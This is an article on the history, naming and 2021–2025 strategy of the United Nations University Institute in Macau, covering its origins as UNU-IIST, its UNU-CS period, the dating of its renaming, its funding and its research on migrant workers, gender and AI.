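# The United Nations University Institute in Macau: its change of name from UNU-CS and its 2021–2025 strategy

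## The institute before it was called UNU Macau

The United Nations University Institute in Macau, or UNU Macau, is a research and training institute of the United Nations in the Macao Special Administrative Region of China. (UN documents use both English spellings of the territory's name.) Its staff study digital technologies and their uses in sustainable development. The institute opened in 1992 as the International Institute for Software Technology (UNU-IIST), became the Institute on Computing and Society (UNU-CS) in 2015, and took its present name a few years later, before its strategic plan for 2021–2025. Its founders had developing countries in mind from the beginning, although the sequence of names could give the impression that the institute moved from software to society and only then to development.

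### The university and its institutes

The parent body, the United Nations University (UNU), dates from 1974 and has its headquarters in Tokyo. Most of its work is research and policy advice for the UN and its member states, but it also does some teaching and had 366 postgraduate students in 2025. According to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), UNU has 13 institutes in 12 countries and 678 personnel. Each institute has its own subject, such as water in Canada, development economics in Helsinki and global health in Kuala Lumpur.

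The UNU Council, a 16-member board, governs the whole system. The UN Secretary-General and the head of UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, jointly appoint twelve of the members, normally for six years. These twelve serve as individuals, not as representatives of their countries. The other four are the Secretary-General, the head of UNESCO, the head of UNITAR (the UN's training institute) and UNU's Rector, who is the university's chief academic and administrative officer. The Council adopts statutes, decides whether to set up new institutes, and approves the work programme and budget. Each institute has a director, who is responsible for its budget, research and operation, and an advisory board, which can make recommendations but not decisions (United Nations, 2025).

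UNU gets no money from the UN's regular budget. Its funding comes from voluntary contributions (mainly from the governments that host its institutes), project grants and investment income. It counts only income that donors have confirmed and revises its budget as more comes in, so the early figures are always low. For 2024–2025, the Council first approved $113.6 million. The figure had risen to $116.7 million by March 2025, and the latest annual report gives $127.5 million.

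Investment income is the Macau institute's largest source of funds. When a host government endows an institute, UNU puts the capital into a common Endowment Fund, and the institute draws income in proportion to its share. The Secretary-General holds fiduciary responsibility for the fund. In 1999 the Council capped the yearly withdrawal at 5 per cent of the fund's average market value over five years, and the two most recent budgets use 4.5 per cent. According to United Nations University's *UNU Work Programme and Budget Estimates for the Biennium 2026-2027* (2025), the Macau institute expects about $4.3 million of its $5.8 million for the two years to come from the fund. At 4.5 per cent a year, that implies capital of roughly $48 million. Several other institutes have no endowment and depend on hosts and donors renewing their contributions, which UNU regards as a weakness. The Council now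 urges caution about opening new institutes unless the host brings substantial capital.

The legal basis of a United Nations University (UNU) institute is a statute, which the Council adopts, and an agreement with the host government. Under the statute for UNU's electronic governance unit in Portugal, the unit can sign contracts, buy and sell property and go to court, subject to the Rector's approval. The statute also provides for an advisory committee, a head and personnel, but leaves the extent of the unit's privileges and immunities to agreements between UNU and the Portuguese government. The *UNU-IAS Statute*, for the sustainability institute in Tokyo, follows much the same pattern, with a board and a director, and refers to the UN's headquarters agreement with Japan. These documents use an institute's formal name, which can differ from the working name that its staff use in public.

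UNU now sorts its research by the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs), 17 goals for 2030 that UN member states adopted in 2015 as part of the 2030 Agenda for Sustainable Development. They cover areas such as education, gender equality, climate action, ending poverty and hunger, and partnerships among governments, companies and civil society.

### Software for developing countries

The Macau institute is more than twenty years older than the goals. Between 1987 and 1989, UNU carried out two studies of whether developing countries needed a computing institute. The first, for which the Danish computer scientist Dines Bjørner prepared a report, identified subjects such an institute could cover. The second, a feasibility study, argued that the need existed. Based on these studies, the Council decided to establish the institute in Macau, and Bjørner became its first director.

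A paper on the old website of United Nations University (UNU) sets out the plan for the institute. The institute was founded on 12 March 1991, when UNU, the Governor of Macau and the governments of Portugal and China signed the agreements in Macau. Both governments took part because Portugal still administered the territory and would hand it to China in December 1999. The institute started with an endowment of $20 million and a pledge to raise it to $30 million from other sources. It opened in July 1992, and many later accounts give 1992 as the year it was established. *United Nations University* (1992), a survey of the University's activities for 1991, already lists Macau, Maastricht and Caracas as the three main bases for its science and technology programmes.

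Bjørner argued that computers were spreading quickly in developing countries, but people who could write software or teach others to write it were scarce. He thought imported programs would meet only some of these countries' needs. Each country also needed software in its own languages and suited to its own conditions, and an industry that could produce it. He therefore limited the institute to what he called intellectual technology transfer, meaning knowledge, methods and prototypes, and left hardware to the development banks and other UN agencies.

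The training had two stages, as Bjørner later explained to Jesus (2023) for the institute's thirtieth-anniversary booklet. Staff first lectured for two weeks at a university in a developing country, initially in China and then in Vietnam, India, the Philippines and elsewhere. The lecturers picked two to four people from each course to come to Macau as fellows for 12 to 18 months, sometimes longer. A staff member typically supervised three fellows. Some fellows worked on theory and others built systems, and the two groups met in weekly seminars.

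One of the systems was a program for dispatching trains on Chinese railways. Four fellows from Beijing and Shanghai spent more than two years on it in Macau, in collaboration with China's railway ministry. Other fellows worked on software for Vietnam's finance ministry and a radio telephone system for the Philippines. Bjørner recalls that several projects ended in software that people used.

The institute specialised in formal methods. A programmer who uses them first writes down, in mathematical notation, what the program has to do, then turns that description into working code in stages, proving at each stage that the new version still does what the previous one did. The approach is slow, but it catches errors before they are built in, which is very valuable for trains. Bowen (1999), a computer scientist at the University of Reading, wrote *Beijing takes the software pearl in Macau's crown*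 just after spending a summer at the institute. He describes the same mix of fellowships, courses abroad and formal methods, and adds that the staff helped countries with no undergraduate degree in computer science to design one.

The results of all this are harder to judge. Bjørner says that fellows left "on par with the best candidates from the best 'Western' universities", and that they and their supervisors published far more refereed papers than any comparable institute of the time, but he founded the programme and is recalling it three decades later. Bowen, who liked the institute very much, is a better source on what it did than on what became of its fellows when they went home.

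### From better software to four themes

In the 2000s the institute's work spread beyond software engineering. In 2004 it began a programme on electronic governance, which is how governments can use information technology to run their offices and deal with citizens. The programme started with a project for Macao's own administration. The anniversary booklet also lists a project called WaterBase in 2007 and open-source software for environmental and health applications in 2008. The institute also continued its work on formal methods.

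In 2010 the institute set out its newer direction in a five-year plan to apply information and communication technologies to problems of sustainable development. The plan had four research themes: education, governance, health and poverty. The International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD, 2011) reported that the board reviewed the plan on 19–20 September 2011 and that the institute expected to launch a doctoral programme on the same subject in January 2012.

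The short notice says little about how far the work had progressed, but its date shows that the institute had made sustainable development the stated object of its research while its name was still "Software Technology", five years before both the name UNU-CS and the SDGs existed. Bjørner's institute had served development by training people to write good software, whatever the software was for. Under the 2010 plan, researchers were to start from a social problem and look for technology that might help. Some projects from 2011 and 2012 fit that description, including one on electronic governance for sustainable development and one on the secure design of electronic health records. "Accountable Systems Engineering", from the same years, sounds more like the older kind of work, so the change was probably less clear-cut in practice than in the plan.

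Judging by its results, governance was the strongest of the four themes. The group had grown into a full research centre by 2007, when it held its first international conference on electronic governance in Macau. Tomasz Janowski led the programme for ten years, during which it trained hundreds of people in Macau and abroad. Its main local project, e-Macao, had three phases, dealing first with software for electronic government, then with the reorganisation of government offices, and finally with electronic governance more broadly.

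In 2014 the electronic governance work moved from Macau to Portugal, where UNU opened an Operating Unit on Policy-Driven Electronic Governance (UNU-EGOV) at the University of Minho in Guimarães. The unit has done well by most measures. It still runs the conference that began in Macau, which drew 330 participants from 49 countries in 2024, and from 2026 it has its own line in the UNU budget. The anniversary booklet presents the move as growth, which it was for UNU as a whole, but Macau lost the established research group behind one of its four themes before the five-year plan was finished.

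### A fresh start as UNU-CS

Michael Best became director of the Institute on Computing and Society in 2015, while on leave from the Georgia Institute of Technology in the United States. In United Nations University's farewell interview with him, *End of an Era*, he recalls that the staff when he arrived was "just me and one finance person".

This is Best's own recollection, from an interview his employer published as he left, and as founding director he had some reason to remember the building as empty. It is consistent with the governance group's departure the year before. It also bears on whether the institute was new in 2015 or a continuation of the old one. UNU calls Best the inaugural director, and Georgia Tech's 2017 notice *United Nations University Institute* describes UNU-CS as a new research institute. Macao's authorities seem to have regarded it as the old institute with a new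 director. When UNU's rector, David Malone, introduced Best to the territory's chief executive as the newly appointed director, the Macao SAR Government still used the name International Institute for Software Technology and gave 1992 as its founding date.

Both sides had a point, since the staff and the research programme were new but the building was the same. The institute had occupied Casa Silva Mendes, a house from 1905, since 1999, and UNU Macau still has its office there. It also remains one of UNU's endowed institutes, and the endowment may well have made a restart possible. An institute that relied on project grants would have struggled to survive losing the people who win them.

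Under Best, UNU-CS took up the field of information and communication technologies and development (ICTD). Researchers in the field study how computers, phones and networks can help poorer societies, and they draw on social science as much as on engineering. UNU-CS organised the work in three laboratories, which were research themes more than separate departments. A project could belong to one or several of them, and a few experimental projects belonged to none.

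The Digital Peace Lab studied technologies for peacebuilding and human security, including responses to crises and displacement. The Gender Tech Lab worked on technologies that strengthen the position of women and help communities lead their own development. The Small Data Lab studied data that people gather locally. Its researchers wanted to turn this data into knowledge that communities could act on, give citizens trustworthy figures, and correct or fill gaps in global datasets.

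Projects from 2017 match these descriptions fairly well. One was about technology for peacekeeping. The institute also led the research group of EQUALS, an initiative to close the gap between men and women in digital technology. Other work, on technology for migrant workers, led in 2018 to Apprise, a project on tools for identifying exploitation.

This work was quite different from formal methods, and the institute also recruited different people. UNU-IIST had brought software specialists from developing countries to Macau for a year or more, then sent them home to teach and build software. UNU-CS advertised for ICTD scholars and practitioners, and took undergraduate and graduate students as research assistants for at least two months, with free housing and $500 a month. In the 2017 notice, it described itself as a research start-up.

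Best wanted about two-thirds of the institute's effort to go into research and about one-third into policy. He said other parts of UNU divide their time differently, and he thought his institute had roughly achieved the split he wanted. He gave no breakdown of staff time or spending, so the ratio is best read as his goal. It still shows that he put research first, although UNU generally presents itself as a think tank for the UN system.

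He returned to Georgia Tech as scheduled when his leave ended in 2018. By then the institute was using the name UNU Institute in Macau. He left behind a core group of researchers, a small administrative team and a programme for visitors. A public lecture series that he had failed to start was due to begin in early 2019, and the Macao Foundation was about to pay for overdue renovations to the laboratory space. UNU headquarters set up a transitional arrangement and began a worldwide search for his successor.

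## When the name changed, and which name is official

The Macau institute replaced its working name, UNU-CS, most likely in the second half of 2019, and carried on with the same research. Its formal name may never have changed, either then or in 2015. Staff can adopt a new working name for the website and job advertisements without any legal step. A new formal name requires the UNU Council to amend the statute, probably with a matching change to the agreement with the host government. The university can also close an institute and open another in the same building, in which case the new name belongs to a new body.

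### Dating the working name

The institute's website suggests an earlier date. UNU Macau's *UNU Institute in Macau Signs a MOU with City University of Macau* (2018) uses the present name in describing a data science research agreement from 28 May 2018, when Best was still director. UNU Macau's *Temporary Relocation* (2018), a notice of 5 November about moving to City University during the renovation of Casa Silva Mendes, also uses it. UNU's farewell interview with Best even uses the new name when referring to 2015. If these pages were reliable on this point, the institute would already have been called UNU Macau when Best handed it over.

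UNU's old web pages are poor evidence of when the name changed, because someone at UNU later put the new name into them. The clearest case is a press release of 15 March 2019 about a report on women and digital technology. The copy on the EQUALS partnership's own site names the research group's leader as the "United Nations University Institute on Computing and Society" (EQUALS Research Group, 2019). In the copy on the UNU-CS website, the same sentence has "Institute in Macau", although the Twitter account at the end is still @UNU_CS. The UNU copy also has American spellings where the partnership's has British ones, so an editor had clearly worked on the text.

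*Taking Stock* (Sey and Hafkin, 2019) calls the institute UNU-CS, and its suggested citation lists the Institute on Computing and Society as a publisher. Araba Sey was a principal research fellow there and led the EQUALS work, so she would have known the institute's name that month. It is therefore unlikely that UNU used a new name from the start and its partner used the old one out of habit.

Other pages also show signs of relabelling. In an end-of-year message, UNU Macau (2018) calls 2018 the "third year since the establishment of UNU Institute in Macau". That count starts in 2015, and the sentence would make much more sense if it said "UNU-CS". The suggested citation on UNU's website for EQUALS Research Group's *Taking Stock* now wrongly gives the publisher as "UNU Global Health" and the year as 2026. Perhaps the site generates these citations automatically. Either way, the names on its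 older pages aren't enough to show when each name was in use.

Documents with a fixed text are more useful, and those from 2018 all have the old name. United Nations University's (2018) advertisement for Best's successor, which had a closing date of 15 August, described the post as head of "UNU's research institute in Macao (UNU-CS)". The United Nations' *Financial report and audited financial statements* (2018), which covers the university's accounts for 2017, also has UNU-CS, as does the next year's edition (United Nations, 2019). The auditors signed the 2019 edition on 24 July, but the Secretary-General had sent them the accounts in March, so its list of institutes is probably better evidence of the name in use that spring than that summer.

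Job advertisements narrow the date further. UNU-CS's *Visiting Senior Research Fellows* (2019), serial number 22, dates from early in the year and uses the old name, Institute on Computing and Society. A second advertisement that year for the same kind of post, UNU Macau's *Visiting Senior Research Fellows* (2019), serial number 89, uses the new name, Institute in Macau, and directs applications to a "macau" mailbox instead of a "cs" one. Its reference code still contains "CS", as one might expect if the office had only just switched. UNU-CS's *Head of Research* (2019), which has a closing date of 31 July, uses the old name throughout.

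If the serial numbers run in order, the name changed after the first of the fellowship notices and before the end of the year. The head of research notice makes the second half of the year more likely, since an institute is unlikely to advertise one of its most senior posts under a name it has just dropped. The switch was complete by the following spring, when even the reference code in UNU Macau's *Offsite Consultant* (2020), which closed on 31 May 2020, had "MACAU" in place of "CS".

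Less formal sources fit the same dates. In 2019, Qing Huang of the institute's communication team sent an academic mailing list a recruitment notice for posts closing in May and June. Both the notice and her signature use UNU-CS, and a communications officer would be very unlikely to keep using an old name a year after her institute had dropped it. The university's online repository has a collection titled *UNU in Macau Reports* (2019), which a librarian created on 7 November 2019. The title could have been edited later, but the date is about right.

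IGF's *EQUALS Research Open Forum on Gender Digital Equality* (2019) still credited UNU-CS. It describes a session at that year's Internet Governance Forum, the UN's annual meeting on internet policy. Organisers often write session descriptions months ahead, and I would not expect a conference programme to keep up with a name change.

Some doubt remains about 2018 because staff could have used "UNU Institute in Macau" informally before anyone changed the job advertisements. The wording of the director's post shows how easily a description of the place could become a name. An archived copy of the May 2018 page would settle the matter. On the present evidence, the institute was most likely still called UNU-CS when Best left and was renamed under Jingbo Huang, who has been in charge since 2018 according to United Nations University's *Jingbo Huang*.

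The new name also predates the strategic plan for 2021–2025. The institute was already using the name in May 2020, when it advertised for a consultant to work on the plan, so the plan can't have been the source of the name.

The reason for the name change is unknown, and no Council decision or announcement about it has come to light. The Council's March 2021 report, published by the United Nations, lists the "UNU Institute in Macao, China (UNU‐Macao)" and describes its year without commenting on the name. That omission would be odd if the Council had recently amended the statute, but normal if the director had chosen a new working name.

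### The same institute under a new name

Nobody seems to have treated UNU Macau as a new institute in 2019, but UNU's own records are inconsistent about whether UNU-CS was one in 2015. The audited accounts for 2017 include a table of evaluations, taken from an internal UNU paper, which lists UNU-CS as starting in 2015 but last evaluated in 1997. The auditors complained that UNU evaluated its institutes too rarely, and they counted UNU-CS among those with an old evaluation rather than those with none. For that purpose at least, they regarded it as the continuation of UNU-IIST.

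The founding year had become 1992 by the Council's report of March 2021. This is weak evidence of any decision about UNU-CS in particular, because UNU also changed the founding years of other institutes between the two documents. The Maastricht institute's went from 2007 to 1988, and the Tokyo sustainability institute's from 2014 to 1996. Apparently the university had begun to count from an institute's earliest origins instead of its latest reorganisation.

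The institute now counts its age from 1992, and published its thirtieth-anniversary booklet in 2023. The booklet's timeline is a poor guide to the institute's names because it omits UNU-CS, which the institute used for about four years. The omission need not be an attempt to conceal the name, since people who write anniversary books like an unbroken story.

The institute's research stayed the same when its working name changed. The website of Data4SDGs, a partnership on data for sustainable development, calls the institute UNU-Macau but lists the old UNU-CS subjects as its themes: data, gender technology, migrant technology and digital peace. Here too, the new name appears in an older text. The paragraph on gender opens "Twenty-one years after the Beijing Declaration", a UN agreement on women's rights from 1995, so the paragraph must date from about 2016.

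The institute did change how it presented itself. Of the 14 institutes in the Council's 2021 list, only Macau's has a place in its name and no subject. The Maastricht institute's name includes its city, but also "Innovation and Technology". The Macau institute had already outgrown "Software Technology", and a place name fits whatever its staff decide to study next. But outsiders can't tell from a place name what the institute does, so it now puts the phrase "Digital Technologies for Sustainable Development" next to its name.

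The institute kept using its old web address after the name changed, for example in a job notice headlined "UNU Macau is hiring!" The address began with "cs", for computing and society. The pages later moved to a Macau section of the university's main website. The relocation notice of November 2018 is on both sites with the same opening text, but the newer copy lacks the date at the top, which makes the newer site even less useful for dating events.

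The Council's "UNU-Macao" is a variant spelling rather than a further change of name. The institute normally uses Macau, the Portuguese spelling, while the territory's government and UN documents from New York tend to use Macao in English. Both can appear in one text, as when UNU Macau announced its annual report for 2025 and thanked the "Macao SAR Government". Anyone searching for the institute's documents has to try both spellings.

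### The formal name

In 2026, UNU Macau is again using its oldest name publicly. Its About page, *Digital Technologies for Sustainable Development*, opens with "The United Nations University International Institute for Software Technology", followed by "UNU Institute in Macau" in brackets. The home page has the short name as its heading and the full software-technology name underneath.

The full name also appears in the headline of UNU Macau's *The United Nations University International Institute for Software Technology Hosts Delegation* (2026), about a visit on 2 February by officials from the Chinese foreign ministry's office in Macao. The article later reverts to "UNU Institute in Macau". The revival may have started earlier, since UNU Macau (2024) uses "UNU Macau (IIST)" in an account of a Chinese university's visit that March. But staff could have added "IIST" later, just as they changed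 the pages from 2018.

The simplest explanation is that the software-technology name is still the formal one. An institute that now works largely on artificial intelligence gains little publicity from a name chosen around 1990, so it most likely prints the name in full because it is legally correct. Macao's authorities have also used the name consistently. The government was still using it when Best arrived, and the Macao Foundation's message in the anniversary booklet cites a protocol on UNU-IIST. If this explanation is right, UNU-CS and UNU Macau were both working names, and the change from one to the other had no legal effect.

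The protocol may, however, date from before 2015, in which case its wording shows only what the institute was called at the time. The institute also does not consistently use the full name on formal occasions. When UNU Macau (2026) announced a new member of its advisory board in September, it called itself the "United Nations University Institute in Macau", and the headlines about its agreements with Chinese universities that summer use only "UNU Macau", though the signed agreements may be more exact.

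It is also possible that the Council formally adopted the name UNU-CS in 2015 and later restored the original. The audited accounts can't rule this out because they use names inconsistently, calling the institute the "UNU Institute on Computing and Society" in one year's edition and "UNU Computing and Society" in the next. The Council's 2021 report says each institute has a focus "as mandated in its statute and host country agreement", and those documents would settle the question. The Macau statute, with any amendments since 2015, would show whether the Council ever changed the name, and the host agreement would show which name binds the institute in Macau.

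## The strategic plan for 2021–2025

UNU Macau wrote its Strategic Plan 2021–2025 in 2020, two years after Jingbo Huang became director. Bjørner and Best had come to Macau from universities, but Huang had made her career inside the UN. Her UNU biography lists senior posts at the UN Secretariat, the UN Development Programme, UNESCO and the UN System Staff College. She has a doctorate in education from Columbia University, with a specialisation in communication and computing.

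The full text of the plan does not seem to be public. A job notice that UNU Macau wrote soon after the plan was finished gave a short link for details, but the institute's About page now offers an annual report and the anniversary booklet instead. Readers therefore have to rely on staff descriptions of the plan. Most of these are in the booklet, which came out in 2023, about halfway through the plan, so the staff may have credited it with ideas that came later.

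Only two points can be traced to the plan itself. According to the job notice, systems thinking and participatory approaches were the "two major pillars of the research portfolio". In United Nations University's booklet, Huang quotes the plan in calling the institute a "UN-insider", by which she means that it can introduce outside partners to the UN system and work out research agendas with them, while for UN agencies it is a partner that "thinks alike". Thinking alike is an odd selling point for a research institute, since it is useful to the UN partly because its staff may disagree. An undated profile by UNU Macau instead describes the institute as a neutral body that exercises academic freedom.

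Huang describes training as the other part of the strategy, alongside research. The courses covered the use of digital technology for the SDGs, data, the ethics of AI, modelling for policy, and digital behaviour and wellbeing. She intended them for UN managers who run technology projects, government officials who need to understand what they are buying or regulating, and young people who will build the next systems. She also hoped to set up a joint master's or doctoral degree with another university. The institute had expected to start a doctoral programme in 2012.

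No targets from the plan have been found. The undated profile lists five things the institute "strives to" be or do, which may or may not come from the plan. They include leading policy-relevant research on technology for development, becoming the UN's "go-to think tank" on digital questions, and bringing governments, companies and civil society together. None has a number or a date, so they can't be used to judge whether the institute succeeded.

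### Using technology and limiting its harm

The institute calls its subject "digital technologies for sustainable development". It doesn't seem to define the phrase formally, but uses it to mean research and training on how digital technologies help or hinder the SDGs. UNU Macau's *Co-creating a sustainable future for all and with all using digital technologies* gives the institute's mission as amplifying the positive contributions of these technologies and mitigating their risks.

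Huang gives an example of each. Drones can protect UN peacekeepers by improving their reconnaissance, which uses technology to advance a goal. AI in online recruitment can make it harder for people with disabilities to find work, because its training data includes too few of them. In the second example, the researcher studies harm that a technology is already doing, often to people who can't see why they were turned down.

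The two call for different work. Using drones means finding out whether they make peacekeepers safer and what the drawbacks are. Studying recruitment software means getting access to it, testing it for bias, and persuading an employer or regulator to act. The "for" in the institute's phrase fits the first much better than the second, so a reader who knew only the phrase might not guess that the institute does both.

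Serge Stinckwich, a computer scientist and the institute's head of research, argues in the booklet that the good and bad effects have to be studied together, because progress on one SDG can set back another. The recruitment software, for example, might help with the goal on decent work by filling vacancies faster, but hurt the goal on inequality by shutting out disabled applicants. A researcher who looked only at the number of vacancies filled would miss the harm to those applicants.

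### Systems thinking and the participatory approach

The plan uses systems thinking to address this problem. Franz Gatzweiler, a resource economist and senior research adviser at the institute, describes it as thinking about how the many parts of a system interact and feed back on one another. He contrasts it with the usual scientific method, which simplifies a system to isolate a single cause and its effect. Huang compares systems thinking to traditional Chinese medicine, because both treat the patient as a whole. The comparison conveys the idea, but a critic could object that a holistic account can be too vague to prove wrong.

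The second pillar, the participatory approach, means that the people affected by a policy help to frame and carry out the research. In the familiar kind of citizen science, volunteers collect data and scientists decide what to do with it. Stinckwich wants citizens to have a say in that decision too, even when their views conflict. He also has a practical reason for involving them. Universities and public bodies can't build the largest AI systems because they lack the computers and data that private companies have. "What we can do is to empower the citizens", he says. His view is realistic for an institute that spends about $3 million a year.

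Participatory modelling, which Gatzweiler calls "applied systems thinking", combines the two pillars. One of his examples is traffic noise in a city, where the obvious remedy is to take vehicles off the road. A participatory model of the problem might go as follows.

The researchers first bring together a noisy street's residents, drivers, shopkeepers and building owners with the city's traffic engineers. They will probably disagree about what the problem is. The engineers may think of it as an average noise level, while a resident thinks of the motorcycle that wakes her at three in the morning. Gatzweiler says one of the main challenges is getting people to talk in the same language, by which he means their assumptions more than their vocabulary.

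Each participant then explains how they think the street works. For Gatzweiler, a model can be any idea a person has of their own reality, not just a computer program. The researchers combine these ideas into a diagram of causes and effects, in which more vehicles make more noise, hard façades reflect it, and strips of greenery reduce it. A shopkeeper might add that customers arrive by car, and the resident might add that the average hides the noise at night.

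Next, the group tests the remedies on the model. Decibels are a logarithmic scale, so if the city halves the traffic and nothing else changes, the average noise level falls by 10 × log₁₀(2), or about 3 decibels, which most people would barely notice. But the remaining drivers may speed up on the emptier road, and faster cars are louder. Drivers from other streets may also switch to this one, bringing back some of the traffic. A simple calculation leaves out these feedbacks. Sound-absorbing façades and roadside greenery, which Gatzweiler suggests, may help the residents more, with less harm to the shops.

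A policymaker who commissions such a model gets a comparison of the remedies, including their likely side effects and who gains or loses from each. Ideally, she also gets a consensus on what to do. She gets a precise forecast only if someone adds measurements and turns the diagram into a simulation. The result depends heavily on who takes part. Drivers who only pass through the street are unlikely to come to the meetings, so the model may leave out their interests.

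Gatzweiler admits that many policymakers don't want this. They usually ask a scientist for a specific piece of knowledge, and some have told him openly that they are afraid of involving the public. He thinks researchers need to show them that the participatory approach is easier and more effective, and that it supports their authority instead of threatening it. The approach seems unlikely to be easier at first, since a series of workshops takes longer than calling an engineer. Any time saved would have to come later, if fewer people fought the decision, and Gatzweiler gives no example of a city where that happened.

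It is also unclear how far the pillars shaped the institute's research as a whole. UNU Macau's page on its work lists five projects, but only one summary, for a project on pandemic preparedness, mentions involving everyone concerned. Each summary is a single sentence, so this is weak evidence. Still, the pillars are methods, whereas the 2010 plan's four themes and the UNU-CS laboratories were subjects, so staff could study almost any digital topic within the new plan.

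### How the mission statement changed

The institute's one-sentence description of itself changed more slowly than its strategy. According to a 2017 Georgia Tech notice, UNU-CS worked "through high-impact innovations" in computing and communications on the main problems of "developing societies". The Council's March 2021 report, published by the United Nations, has almost the same sentence, although the strategic plan was already finished. The 2021 version adds "information" and "human-centred" to the description of the technologies and changes "through" to "from".

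With that small change, the Council's version makes innovations the cause of the challenges, whereas in the UNU-CS version they were the way to meet those challenges. The change is more likely a slip than a deliberate revision, although it would suit an institute that had begun to study the harm technology does. "Human-centred" is a term of praise, so it is an odd description of the source of a problem, and the institute's own recruiting text still had "through" after the plan was finished.

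The sentence describing the institute's work had changed by the Council's report of March 2025, also from the United Nations. The institute now did "policy-relevant research on digital technologies and the Goals", meaning the SDGs, to support evidence-based, knowledge-driven and participatory decision-making. "Digital technologies" just shortens the old list of information, computing and communications. The references to the goals and to policy are new, and "participatory" brings in one of the two pillars, but the sentence doesn't mention systems thinking.

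The more important change is the removal of "developing societies". The SDGs apply to every country, so the new sentence would cover a study of recruitment software in Germany as well as one of mobile phones in Kenya. The institute still directs much of its training and networking at the Global South, so the change probably widened what its staff could study without changing whom they mainly wanted to help. A one-page profile by UNU Macau (2026) drops the reference to decision-making from the opening sentence and describes a think tank for "research, training and education", which gives teaching more prominence than the Council's version did.

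### The institute's choice or the university's

Formally, the institute had a good deal of freedom, since UNU's charter guarantees academic freedom in the choice of subjects and methods. Other UNU institutes were also writing plans, including the water institute in Canada, which began a new one in 2020 with four areas of work, all about water.

But the university had already settled the general direction. According to United Nations University's *Global Communications Strategy 2020-2024*, the UNU-wide strategic plan for those years aimed to add value to debates and policy on peace, development and sustainability. The plan's first objective was "policy-relevant programming". In its report on 2022, the university was still using the plan's objectives to assess progress (United Nations University, 2023). Huang's emphasis on policy and on being a UN insider fits this aim closely, whereas Best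 had put research first.

Even the Macau institute's slogan has a precedent. When UNU rebranded itself in 2019, it adopted a vision of generating knowledge "with diverse global stakeholders" for a "secure, equitable, and sustainable future for all". The Macau version is to "co-create a sustainable future for all and with all". The last three words, which express the participatory approach, are the institute's own contribution, although the university's version also has a hint of them. (The institute most likely changed its working name in the same year as the rebranding. The timing suggests a connection, but no more than that.)

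A second influence on the plan was Secretary-General António Guterres's roadmap for digital cooperation, published in June 2020 while the institute was working on the plan. The roadmap covered internet access, digital skills, human rights online, artificial intelligence and security, among other subjects. According to the Council's 2021 report, the institute's new research portfolio, which included a team on AI governance, covered prominent issues from the Secretary-General's agenda. The same report mentions a five-year partnership with the charity Caritas Macau on community development, social innovation and civil society groups' ability to withstand cyberattacks. That agreement owes more to the institute's location and its interest in participation than to any instructions from UN headquarters in New York.

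The institute set up its AI team four years before United Nations University's *Strategy 2025-2029* (2024) listed AI, new energy technology and life science as themes that the university "must also explore". The early start gave the institute experience, but by then several other institutes were also working on AI. The new strategy's three priorities are knowledge, partnerships and impact, and it puts much more weight on the Global South, where UNU has few of its institutes.

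On balance, the institute followed the university in making its research serve UN policy and took many of its subjects from the Secretary-General. Its clearest independent choice was to pair systems thinking with participation, a combination that appears in neither of the university's aims for 2020–2024 described above. The institute also needed no direction from headquarters to work on development, which had been its purpose since Bjørner's time.

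### After 2025

UNU Macau does not appear to have published a successor to the plan. In *Message from the Director*, Huang (2025) looked back on the plan's last year without mentioning the plan. Instead, she wrote about carrying out the Pact for the Future and the Global Digital Compact, which UN member states adopted in 2024. When UNU Macau announced its 2025 annual report, it promised only to continue research, education and training, and to promote cooperation among developing countries.

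UNU Macau seems to have a plan and key performance indicators (KPIs) that it has not made public. Under the university's 2025–2029 strategy, each institute gets an internal implementation plan. The successful candidate is expected to develop research based on "the Institute plan and KPI", according to UNU Macau's job notice *Senior Researcher*, which was open until 6 September 2026. Other UNU institutes have been more open. The global health institute in Kuala Lumpur launched a strategic plan for 2024–2028, and the water institute has released UNU-INWEH's *Strategic Plan 2025-2029* (2026).

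Although the plan has ended, UNU Macau's current page on its work still lists the plan's two pillars, complex systems thinking and the participatory approach, as the basis of its research. However, responsible AI now comes first in the page's list of subjects.

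## How the research themes changed

In 2017 the institute's researchers were working on migrant workers, the digital gender gap, peacekeeping and local data. By 2026 almost all of its public events were about artificial intelligence (AI), and so was much of its research. Several older projects continued throughout the 2021–2025 strategic plan, and AI became the institute's main subject only around 2024.

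### Screening workers for exploitation

Hannah Thinyane, a computer scientist, joined the institute in 2016, when researchers could choose almost any subject that combined technology with sustainable development. She started Migrant Tech, a programme on low-paid migrant workers. Its main project was Apprise, an app that helps inspectors and charity workers recognise possible victims of trafficking.

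Her team began with more than 30 consultations in Thailand with police, international organisations, charities and survivors of trafficking. The Mekong Club, a Hong Kong charity that works with companies against modern slavery, helped to set them up. Hannah Thinyane told Jesus that the participants described several problems with first interviews. The conversations weren't private, many front-line staff didn't know the signs of trafficking, and the worker and interviewer often didn't share a language. Workers also distrusted the people around them, who might include their employer.

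To use the app, the inspector hands the worker a phone and headphones. The worker picks a language and answers a series of yes-or-no questions that bystanders can't hear. The inspector then sees which signs of exploitation came up, with advice on what to do next, which in an extreme case is to take the person straight to a shelter. The app also tells workers if they seem to be in a vulnerable situation and asks whether they want help to leave.

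Thailand's labour ministry and navy piloted Apprise at the centres where officials inspect fishing boats entering and leaving port. The team later made a second app, Apprise Audit, for workplaces such as factories. It pools the answers of everyone at a site, so one worker's complaint can lead to changes without revealing who made it.

In 2023 the UN's migration agency was still using the first app, while the Mekong Club and Diginex, a company Hannah Thinyane had joined, maintained the second. Thinyane gives no figures for how many exploited workers Apprise misses or how many others it wrongly flags, so it is hard to tell how well it works. A frightened worker could also answer "no" to every question, even with headphones on. Thinyane acknowledged this sort of limit, saying "It's never just a technology problem."

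Migrant Tech continued after the change of name and into the first year of the strategic plan. UNU Macau (2021) lists a study for the International Labour Organization among that year's highlights. The researchers looked at how people from Sri Lanka, Nepal and the Philippines used digital technology while being recruited for jobs in Hong Kong or Malaysia.

### The digital gender gap

The gender research also began under UNU-CS. In 2016 the institute co-founded EQUALS with the International Telecommunication Union (ITU, the UN's telecoms agency), UN Women, the International Trade Centre and GSMA, the mobile industry association. The institute led the EQUALS research group, which studied how far women were behind men in access to digital technology, in digital skills and in leadership of the industry, along with the causes and possible remedies. The group's main result was the 2019 report *Taking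 Stock*, a collection of existing data and evidence.

The institute joined a European offshoot, EQUALS-EU, in 2021, and in 2023 it was preparing a hackathon for young people in Macau and the surrounding region. By then it treated gender more as part of its other subjects than as a separate project. Its later studies of cybersecurity and AI both had versions about women, usually requested by UN Women or the ITU.

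### From missing data to cyber resilience

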